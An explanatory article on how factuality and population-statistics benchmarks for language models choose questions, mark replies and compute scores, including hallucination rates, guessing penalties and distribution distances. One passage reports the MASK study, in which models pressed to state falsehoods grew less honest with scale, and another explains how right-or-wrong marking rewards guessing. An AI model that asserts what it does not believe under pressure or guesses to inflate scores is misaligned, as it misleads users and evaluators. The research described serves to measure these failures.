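# Factual knowledge and population knowledge in tests of language model truthfulness

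## Questions with one answer and questions about a population

Large language models learn from huge collections of text to predict which text comes next. People use them to answer questions, so researchers test how often the answers are true, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers used to score models. Most of these questions ask for a fact. A smaller and newer group asks how common something is among people, such as what share of 45-year-old women have diabetes. The two kinds require different knowledge and different marking, but a score on the first is easily mistaken for a measure of both.

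In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) contrast a question about the capital of England with one about the sex of a computer science graduate in the United States. London is the only correct answer to the first question, but the second has no single correct answer because most such graduates are men and many are women. A person who answers "male" names the more common case without saying how much more common it is.

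A full answer to the second question gives the shares of men and women. NCES (2022), the statistics centre of the US Department of Education, lists 104,874 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences for the academic year 2020–21, of which women earned 22,953. The right answer for that degree and year is therefore 78.1% male and 21.9% female.

Questions with one agreed answer test factual knowledge, and responses are marked right or wrong. Population knowledge is knowledge of how common traits and outcomes are in a population and its subgroups. Saying that a model has either kind of knowledge means only that its answers match the facts or the frequencies. The distinction does not depend on any theory of how the model works internally.

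### What makes an answer correct

Tests of factual knowledge check whether a reply matches an accepted answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of some 14,000 questions built from the open database Wikidata. PopQA counts a reply as correct if it contains any of the accepted answers, so the "one agreed answer" can be a short list. If Wikidata gives a person two occupations, the model only has to name one, and the test doesn't measure how often it would name each.

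Answering a question about a population requires knowing the proportions. Suppose someone picks a hundred of those 2020–21 bachelor's graduates at random and asks a model for the sex of each, with no other information. A model that always replies "male" will be right about 78 times, and no other policy does better, but its replies describe the graduates badly because they include no women. A second model that replies "male" 78 times and "female" 22 times, in random order, matches the population almost exactly but is right about only 66 of the graduates. This conflict between guessing individuals correctly and matching the population doesn't arise when the question is the capital of England, because a model that answers London 78 times and Manchester 22 times has simply made 22 mistakes.

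The reference answer to a population question also depends on more details, such as the year, the degree level and the field. According to NCES, women earned 37.1% of computer science bachelor's degrees in 1983–84 and 17.6% in 2010–11. In 2020–21 they earned 33.8% of the master's degrees, one and a half times their share of bachelor's degrees. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, includes a table showing that women were 25.9% of the 2,595 recipients in 2024. That figure combines 23.8% in computer science proper with 30.5% in the neighbouring fields.

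These numbers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The phrase "a computer science graduate in the US" doesn't specify which question is meant, or even whether the graduates are one year's class or everyone alive who holds the degree. Facts also depend on dates and conditions, but a question about the capital of England needs very little clarification. Anyone who scores a model on a population question has to choose a population first, and any disagreement between the model's answer and the reference may arise partly because they describe different populations.

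### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

In statistics, a population is the whole set of people a question is about, at a stated time and place. A subgroup is the part of the population that shares one or more traits, such as women, or women over 45 who do not smoke. A distribution lists each possible value of a trait and the share of people who have it, and the shares add up to 100%.

The table below distinguishes three kinds of distribution, using invented counts for a town of 1,000 adults.

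| | Diabetes | No diabetes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 24 | 576 | 600 |
| 45 and over | 96 | 304 | 400 |
| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The marginal distribution of a trait is the share of the whole population with each value of that trait. If 120 of 1,000 adults have diabetes, the marginal distribution of diabetes is 12% yes and 88% no. The name comes from writing these totals in the margins of a table.

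A conditional distribution is the spread of one trait within a subgroup. For example, 24 out of 600 adults under 45 have diabetes (4%), compared with 96 out of 400 adults aged 45 and over (24%). Statisticians write the second figure as P(diabetes | 45 and over) = 0.24 and read the bar as "given". That figure differs from the share of adults with diabetes who are 45 and over, which is 96 out of 120, or 80%.

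The joint distribution gives the share of the whole town with each combination of the two traits, shown in the four inner cells: 2.4%, 57.6%, 9.6% and 30.4%. A joint share is the conditional share times the subgroup's share of the town. For older adults with diabetes, it is 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

Anyone who has the joint distribution can work out the other two by adding and dividing, but the reverse does not hold. If the table's row and column totals stayed the same but age made no difference to diabetes, the first column would read 72 and 48 instead of 24 and 96. In both versions of the town, 12% of people have diabetes and 40% are 45 or over, so a model could give both figures correctly without being able to tell which version it was describing. For this reason, Plečko and colleagues rank the kinds of distribution from the average of a single trait up to the joint distribution of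 many, with each level requiring more refined knowledge.

People often ask a model questions that depend on several traits. In an example from the same paper, a user with persistent fatigue gives her age (45), her sex, her body mass index (29) and that she does not smoke, and asks for the baseline probability that she has diabetes. She needs the rate among people who share all four traits, rather than the national rate. Each added trait divides the population into more and smaller subgroups, each with its own rate. Two sexes, six age bands, five education levels and five income levels already make 300 subgroups.

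Marginal, conditional and joint questions differ in difficulty even when models are given the evidence. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, gave models batches of YouTube comments about new films and songs and asked how many comments were positive (marginal), how many of those about the actors were positive (conditional), and which pairing of topic and attitude was most common (joint). They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models found marginal questions easiest, conditional ones harder, and joint ones hardest.

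### Truthfulness, factuality and honesty

Papers about wrong answers also use the words truthfulness, honesty and factuality, which have different meanings. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relays a linesman's mistaken offside call in good faith, and so is honest but not truthful. Factuality is the form of truthfulness that benchmarks usually measure. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the word only for agreement with world knowledge, not for agreement with a supplied text, which may be fiction. Honesty is harder to measure because the tester needs to know what the model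 believes as well as what it says. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. They put models under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement, then asked each model about the same point three times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. They defined accuracy as agreement between belief and truth, and honesty as agreement between statement and belief. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They conclude that the popular truthfulness benchmarks mostly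 measure accuracy, and that developers who report them as evidence of honesty are misreading them.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for Dutch public bodies in *From Values to Benchmarks*. They use "honesty" differently, to mean that a model admits when it cannot or should not answer, which is closer to what other authors call abstention. They too found that high factuality did not imply high honesty, but they measured a different trait from the one Ren and colleagues measured.

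All these definitions are somewhat harder to apply to population questions. Friedl and colleagues point out that when an agent thinks several values are possible, a question about the value has at least four readings. It may ask for a value the agent outright believes, for its credence in each value, for the expected value, or for its best guess. They choose the last reading. An answer is then honest if the agent considers no other value more probable, and truthful if it is the actual value. The choice of reading hardly matters for the capital of England, but it matters a lot for the graduate, because "male" is an honest best guess whether the model puts the male share at 55% or at 95%. The honest answer therefore doesn't reveal the model's estimate of that share, which is what a population question is meant to find out.

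Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are the same as its truthful ones, provided its information is enough to identify the true value. That condition fails for a graduate picked at random. A model that knew the degree statistics perfectly and honestly gave its best guess each time would still say something false about every woman in the sample.

### A clash of terms

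"Factual knowledge" has a more consistent meaning than "population knowledge". *When Not to Trust Language Models* defines it as a triple of subject, relationship and object, which for the opening example would be England, capital, London. The object can be a number, so a single statistic can count as a fact even though it describes a population. Ren and colleagues, for example, treat the proposition that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4% as a fact with a known answer.

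Population knowledge has several names. Plečko and colleagues mostly call it "probabilistic" or "observational" knowledge. "Observational" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates what one can learn by watching from what would happen if one intervened and from what would have happened had things gone otherwise. Knowing that diabetes is more common among heavier people is observational knowledge, but knowing how losing weight would change a person's risk is not. In their review of earlier work, Plečko and colleagues also use the term "descriptive knowledge", which they contrast with factual knowledge. Guo and colleagues use "distributional" and draw the same contrast, but their models infer the distribution from comments they are given, so a good score is evidence of careful reading and counting and little evidence of what a model has retained from training.

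"Descriptive" is the word most likely to mislead, because papers use it in different senses. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use it for any question about how the world is, as opposed to "normative" questions about how it should be. A question about the capital of England is descriptive in their sense but the opposite in the sense used by Plečko and colleagues. The descriptive questions in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which range from US asylum claims to whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the larger share of Christians, include both questions of fact and questions about populations.

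Then there is a title that looks like a direct hit and is not. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, study single facts, again as triples, such as Shakespeare, occupation, playwright. What is statistical is the method. They had noticed that the model Alpaca-7B completed a prompt about William Shakespeare's job correctly, but made him a boatman when the prompt used his nickname, the Swan of Avon. So they average over many wordings and ask how much more probable the right object o becomes once the prompt specifies both the subject s and the relation r:

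KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

The first ratio compares the full prompt with prompts that name Shakespeare but don't specify the relation, and the second compares it with prompts that ask for an occupation but don't specify the person. A score well above 1 means that the model produces "playwright" because of the whole question, rather than because the word is common near Shakespeare's name or among occupations generally. The formula uses the same notation as the diabetes table, including the bar for "given", but every P is the probability that a model will produce certain words, which no survey or census could confirm or correct.

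## How a factuality benchmark turns answers into a score

A factuality benchmark tests how often a model states facts correctly. The percentage score depends on which questions the testers include, which answers they accept, how they word the request, who marks the replies, how they treat "I don't know", and how they combine the marks. These decisions explain why such benchmarks contain so few questions about populations, and why a model can rank first on one measure and do badly on another.

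### Choosing questions with one answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, set the pattern for testing short facts. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) hired people to write its 4,326 questions, as described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Writers could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time. After examining the mismatches, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

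The question writers also had to find questions that at least one existing OpenAI model got wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the set correctly, but this is a poor estimate of how often it was right in ordinary use, since the questions were chosen to be hard.

SimpleQA is now mostly of historical interest. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics in it. *SimpleQA Verified* cuts it down to 1,000 cleaner questions and gives numerical answers an acceptable range, so that a rounded answer can still count as correct.

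A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), used a model instead of human question writers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An agent running on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. This method is much cheaper than hiring writers, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

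The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, fixed faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on it than on the first version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Why population questions drop out

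The question of what share of 45-year-old women have diabetes would fail SimpleQA's rules for the same reasons that make it a population question. The answer varies with the year and the population chosen, as does the share of women among computer science graduates. It also depends on whether the survey counted only diagnosed cases or tested people's blood, and two good surveys can disagree.

The agent behind AA-Omniscience rejected a question of this type from another field as too ambiguous to repair. The question was how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound. The agent kept a question about the heating value of coal coke because a reference work gives that value as 24.8 million Btu per short ton.

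A writer can give a population question a single answer by naming the source, the year and the definition, and some benchmarks include official statistics as quiz items in this form. AA-Omniscience mostly excludes such items, because its rules bar questions that depend on knowing a particular source, except in fields such as law, where the text itself is the subject. The remaining population questions are about populations that textbooks treat as uniform. One item is about the number of arteries that cross the brim of the pelvis in adult men, which has a single answer only because anatomy books describe a standard body.

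Testers can keep questions with unstable answers if they do more work. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the replies by hand against their own reference answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A test made only of stable, context-free facts cannot detect such errors. But 22 questions are a small sample, and checking thousands of questions with the same care would hardly be practical.

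### Whether TruthfulQA is an exception

TruthfulQA looks like the best candidate for a factuality benchmark that covers populations, because two of its 38 categories are called "Statistics" and "Stereotypes". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which people often get wrong because of a common misconception or superstition, to test whether models that learn from human text also pick up human errors. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

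The statistics and stereotypes categories are small, with 5 and 24 questions, or 3.5% of the whole set together. Some questions in other categories, such as sociology, also concern groups of people. The marking is a bigger limitation than the small number of questions. Each question has a list of true answers and a list of false ones, and the marker decides which list a reply resembles. Suppose a question asked whether all computer science graduates are men. "No, some are women" would be marked true, whether the model that gave this answer estimated women's share at 2% or 22%.

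TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, because a model that declines to answer has stated no falsehood. A model that refused every question about groups would get full marks for truthfulness on the stereotype items, though Lin, Hilton and Evans report separately how informative the answers are. These items are therefore an exception only in their subject matter. They can show that a model avoids endorsing a false generalisation, but they do not measure whether it knows the rate.

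Like SimpleQA, TruthfulQA has become less useful over time. Its questions have been public since 2021, so newer models have probably been trained on many of them. Turner and Kurzeja also showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version most of the time without using the question. Evans and colleagues have since released a version with two options per question to make such rules less effective.

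### Asking the questions and marking the replies

A benchmark that lets a model search the web tests something different from one that requires it to rely on its training. AA-Omniscience allows no tools and supplies no documents. Its prompt tells the model to give only the answer, and that saying it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly.

A second model then marks the replies, so that people don't have to read thousands of them for every new release. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its marks agreed best with those of human graders. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. The marking model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of four labels. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty instead of giving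 a figure counts as not attempted.

This method handles numerical answers poorly. The marking instructions published with the first version count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. They also accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Such cases probably have little effect on an average over thousands of questions, most of which don't depend on a decimal place. In a test made of percentages, they would matter a good deal, and so would the fact that the labels ignore how far off a wrong answer is. A model that answers 28 to the coal coke question gets the same mark as one that answers 280.

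Longer replies need to be split up before marking, because a single reply can contain both true and false statements. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides ChatGPT's replies to 847 prompts, covering world knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and writing, into 4,425 segments. Human annotators labelled each segment as true or false, noted the type of error and linked to evidence. *FELM* uses these labels to test how well other models can find the false segments. Even GPT-4 was poor at finding them, though giving it retrieved documents helped.

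FELM's replies all come from a 2023 model, so it cannot measure how factual current models are. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) automates the checking by having a model break a long reply into individual claims and look each one up with a search engine. This still requires claims that a search can settle as true or false, so a statement as loose as "most computer science graduates are men" would pass.

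### Three measures from one set of marks

Once every reply has a label, someone has to decide what an abstention is worth. An ordinary accuracy score treats "I don't know" as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. SimpleQA reports abstentions as a separate category, and combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. AA-Omniscience uses three measures, which Jackson and colleagues define from the numbers of correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstaining (a) replies:

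Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions it does not get right that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores the rest. It runs from −100 to 100.

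Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index on version 1.1 when it appeared in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. Out of every 100 questions, the model answered 58 correctly and missed 42. It gave wrong answers to about 5 of those 42, or 11%, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 37. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives 53 or 54, depending on the rounding.

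The most accurate models have quite different results. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy before its successor came out, at 68%, but a net score of only 46. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 22 in every 100. Those 22 were among the 32 it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. The table compares these results with those of Gemini 4 Argon, from the same model family as Carbon, using counts per 100 questions worked out from the published scores.

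| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but hardly anyone choosing between them would treat them as equivalent. Fable 5.1 answers 20 more questions correctly in every 100, and Argon makes a tenth as many mistakes.

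Newer models still answer many questions correctly but often fail to hold back when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and reports a hallucination rate of 59% for it. The same pattern appeared in the first version of the test, where Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively.

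A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of its answers that are wrong. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 69%, but it gave about 90 right or wrong answers per 100 questions, and only about a quarter of those were wrong. A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones.

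The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one of the ten questions on which it now abstains or gives a partial answer, its 22 errors would be out of 31 misses instead of 32, and its hallucination rate would rise to 71% with no new errors. The rate is therefore best read together with accuracy.

Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on its own test.

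All three AA-Omniscience measures are averages over the whole question set, so they can hide large differences between subjects. On the first version, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions of version 1.1 were almost identical, so leaked questions seem to be less of a worry for now.

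### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because of how benchmarks award marks. The first of its two parts shows that a model trained on text should make some errors even if the text contains none. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern and appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

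The second part is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, naming a random date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know" gives it none. More generally, a best guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is never worse. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nearly all gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

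OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors. On the AA-Omniscience index, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

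The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing scores q − k(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to include the threshold, so that the model is told how confident it should be before answering. Wei, Karina and colleagues had already suggested a penalty of this kind for SimpleQA, and Jackson and colleagues adopted it with k set to 1. However, their prompt discourages wrong answers without including a threshold, so a model has to infer one.

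The size of the penalty can decide which model wins. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats the two Gemini models in the table. Jackson and colleagues mention half a point as a possible future setting, which would still leave Fable 5.1 about one point ahead of Carbon. With a one-point penalty, Carbon wins easily. With a nine-point penalty, Argon wins with a score of about 29, while Fable 5.1 falls to around −130. All these scores come from the same replies, and the models might well have abstained more if the prompt had announced a nine-point penalty. No setting is neutral, because a pharmacist can tolerate fewer errors than someone brainstorming quiz questions.

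A penalty in one benchmark does little to discourage guessing if the others still reward it, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the mainstream tests rather than add a few more hallucination tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, also criticizes every major evaluation for rewarding guessing. The company has only partly changed its own overall ranking. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%.

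Penalties also rest on the assumption that a question has one right answer, which the model is sure or unsure of. A question could, for example, ask for the sex of one of the 2020–21 computer science graduates mentioned earlier, picked at random. Because 78.1% of them were men, a model that knows the degree statistics perfectly can be 78% sure of "male". With a penalty of one or three points it should say "male", and with a penalty of nine it should decline to answer. Neither reply includes the 78% figure, and the marking scheme cannot give credit for it.

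## How a population benchmark turns survey data into a score

A population benchmark can give credit for the 78% figure that right-or-wrong marking ignores. Testers compare a model's probabilities with frequencies from a survey, census or administrative record, and closer matches score higher. They have to choose a source of true rates, a way to measure distance and a rule for how bad an answer must be to score zero. Plečko and colleagues made these choices for a benchmark about the US population, and other reasonable choices would have produced quite different scores.

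### Ten sources and 169 tasks

The true rates come from ten public sources, most of them government surveys. Each task pairs an outcome, such as whether a person has ever used marijuana, with one or more traits, such as age, that divide the population into subgroups. The table shows how many tasks use each source, counted from the list that Plečko and colleagues published.

| Source | Outcomes | Tasks with one trait | Tasks with two to five traits |
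|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Finances, 2022 | Assets, debt, home ownership, food spending | 15 | 11 |
| American Community Survey, 2023 | Employment, salary, education | 12 | 0 |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, 2023 | Medical spending, visits, insurance | 10 | 11 |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 2023 | Alcohol, cigarettes, illegal drugs | 10 | 33 |
| General Social Survey, 2022 | Political views, party | 10 | 0 |
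| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), 2023 | Exercise, diabetes, other health conditions | 9 | 39 |
| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), 2021–2023 | Diabetes, alcohol, age by body mass index | 4 | 0 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023 | Sex and race of workers by occupation | 2 | 0 |
| FBI arrest statistics | Sex and race by type of crime | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Education | Sex of graduates by type of degree | 1 | 0 |
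| Total | | 75 | 94 |

Each task has a question template. For marijuana use by age, the template is "Has a person aged … ever used marijuana?", and filling in different ages produces one question per subgroup. Plečko and colleagues worded the templates to resemble the questions interviewers had asked respondents. They then obtained a probability for each possible answer, either from the model's choice among the answers or by asking it for a percentage.

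In the tasks with one conditioning trait, the outcome can have more than two possible answers, as with political party. The other 94 tasks cover eight yes-or-no outcomes: diabetes, high blood pressure, depression, health insurance, home ownership, and the use of cigarettes, marijuana and cocaine. Plečko and colleagues call these tasks high-dimensional, though 42 of them combine only two traits and 32 combine three. Only three tasks use all five available traits (age, sex, race, education and income).

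Tasks that combine several traits are valuable because ready-made tables of the answers are hard to find. The FBI and the departments of Education and Labor publish the figures behind the one-trait tasks online, so a model's training data may include the exact answers. In their May 2025 technical report, Plečko and colleagues give this as a reason to emphasise the tasks with several traits.

Plečko and colleagues rank distributions from marginal to joint, but every task on the list tests the conditional distribution of a single outcome. No task covers how often two outcomes, such as diabetes and depression, occur together. No task matches the tired 45-year-old's question about diabetes either, because her question includes her body mass index and smoking. Body mass index appears in the tasks only by itself, and smoking appears only as an outcome. The list also covers subjects unevenly. If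 each one-trait task counts equally, household finances have fifteen times the weight of college degrees.

### From respondents to true rates

Some sources report national figures directly. Others release each respondent's answers with a sample weight, which is the number of people in the population that the respondent represents. Weights are necessary because survey organisations often interview a larger share of some groups than of others, so that they have enough people from those groups to study.

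Suppose a survey covers 50 older people, who each represent 1,000 people, and 50 younger people, who each represent 4,000. If 20 of the older respondents and 5 of the younger ones have diabetes, the raw share is 25%. The weighted share is lower, at (20 × 1,000 + 5 × 4,000) / 250,000, or 16%, because older people make up a larger share of the survey than of the population.

For tasks with one conditioning trait, Plečko and colleagues sort the respondents into subgroups and calculate the share who gave each answer. This stops working when several traits divide the sample into small subgroups. Dividing each of the 300 subgroups of sex, age, education and income mentioned earlier into five racial categories would make 1,500. If a subgroup contains 12 respondents and its true rate of diabetes is 10%, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12 has diabetes, in which case the estimated rate would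 be zero.

For the tasks with two or more traits, Plečko and colleagues therefore estimate the rates with LightGBM, a program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. It can use data from similar subgroups to estimate the rate in a small one. To keep respondents' own answers from influencing the predictions for them, they use five-fold cross-validation: they split the respondents into five parts, fit the program to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part.

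The "true rate" in these 94 tasks is thus an estimate from another machine-learning model. If LightGBM smooths away a real difference between two small subgroups, a language model that correctly captures the difference will lose points. The counts for these subgroups are too small to show reliably which model is correct.

Other teams have avoided this problem by calculating the human answers from larger samples. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models predict the answers of groups of people in surveys and experiments, left out groups defined by more than one trait, such as women aged 30 to 49, because smaller groups would have made the human answers too noisy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which also compares models with survey respondents, prompts models with only about 100 respondents per question but always calculates the human distributions from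 the full dataset. Both approaches make the reference figures more reliable, but a test without combined traits cannot show whether a model could answer a question as specific as the 45-year-old's.

### Measuring the distance

Once they have a true distribution and a model's distribution for each subgroup, Plečko and colleagues calculate how far apart the two are. Writing P for the true shares and M for the model's probabilities, the distance is

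D = Σ(x) P(x) · Σ(y) |P(y | x) − M(y | x)|

The second sum adds up the absolute difference between the true share and the model's probability for each possible answer y. The first sum averages these totals over the subgroups x, weighting each subgroup by its share of the population, P(x).

A simple example uses one group, the 2020–21 computer science graduates, of whom 78.1% were men. A model that answers 60% male and 40% female is off by 0.181 on each answer, so the distance is 0.362. With two possible answers, the distance is always twice the gap on either one. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2.

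Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. Half of it is the total variation distance, one of ten measures that Gibbs and Su (2002) compare in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. In the example, the total variation distance is 0.181, the smallest share of the graduates whose sex would have to be changed for the true distribution to match the model's.

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy:

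KL = Σ(y) P(y) · log( P(y) / M(y) )

One of the two reasons Plečko and colleagues avoid this divergence is that it can be infinite. As Gibbs and Su note, this happens when a model gives a probability of zero to an answer that some people give, because the fraction then has a denominator of zero. It could easily happen here, since 0% is one of the options when Plečko and colleagues ask a model for a probability directly. A single 0% for heroin use in one age group would make the distance for the whole task infinite, however good the other answers were.

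The other reason is that KL divergence is sensitive to rare events. It penalizes an estimate of 0.1% for a true rate of 1% slightly more than an estimate of 58% for a true rate of 50%, although the second error is about nine times as large by L1 distance. Neither measure is wrong. An epidemiologist who studies a rare disease may well care more about the first error, because that estimate is off by a factor of ten.

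*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) compares model-generated and real survey answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, so it is never infinite.

The L1 distance also ignores the order of the answers, which matters for outcomes such as salary, net worth and medical spending. Suppose 20% of a group belongs in the lowest band of net worth. A model that puts these people in the next band up is at a distance of 0.4 from the truth, and so is a model that counts them all as millionaires. The Wasserstein distance, which Gibbs and Su also describe, would be larger for the second model, because it depends on how far the misplaced people have to move. Answers to yes or no questions have no order, so this problem affects only some of the one-trait tasks.

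### Setting the zero point

A distance of 0.362 means little by itself, so Plečko and colleagues compare it with the distance of a rule that requires hardly any knowledge. The score for a task is

S = 100 × max( 1 − D / D₀, 0 )

where D₀ is the distance between the truth and the nearest such baseline. A model that matches the truth exactly scores 100, and one that is no closer than the baseline scores 0.

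The even-guess baseline gives every answer the same probability, which is 50% each for a yes or no question. By itself, this baseline is too easy to beat when the outcome is rare. If 2% of people have used a drug, an even guess is a distance of 0.96 from the survey result. A model that answered 0% for everyone would be at a distance of 0.04 and score 96, even though its answer would show only that the drug is uncommon.

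Plečko and colleagues therefore add a second baseline for yes-or-no outcomes. It assigns every subgroup a probability of 0% if the outcome's overall rate is at most 50%, and 100% if the rate is higher. They treat this baseline as representing effectively no knowledge of probabilities, although it requires knowing whether the overall rate is above 50%. The score uses whichever baseline is closer to the truth, so an answer of 0% for the rare drug now gets no credit.

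If an outcome has the same rate r in every subgroup, and r is below 50%, the all-or-nothing rule is at a distance of 2r and the even guess is at 1 − 2r. The all-or-nothing rule is closer when r is below 25%, the two are equally close at 25%, and the even guess is closer above that. As a result, a model can lose very different numbers of points for the same error. The table shows this for a model that is wrong by three percentage points in every subgroup, which always puts it at a distance of 0.06.

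| True rate | Nearest baseline | Baseline distance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.10 | 40 |
| 25% | 0% or 50% | 0.50 | 88 |
| 45% | 50% | 0.10 | 40 |

Dividing by the baseline distance restores much of the sensitivity to rare outcomes that the L1 distance lacks. This seems reasonable for rare outcomes, where a three-point error is larger than the true rate. It is harder to justify near 50%, where an estimate of 48% for a true rate of 45% would satisfy most people but scores only 40 because a guess of 50% is also close.

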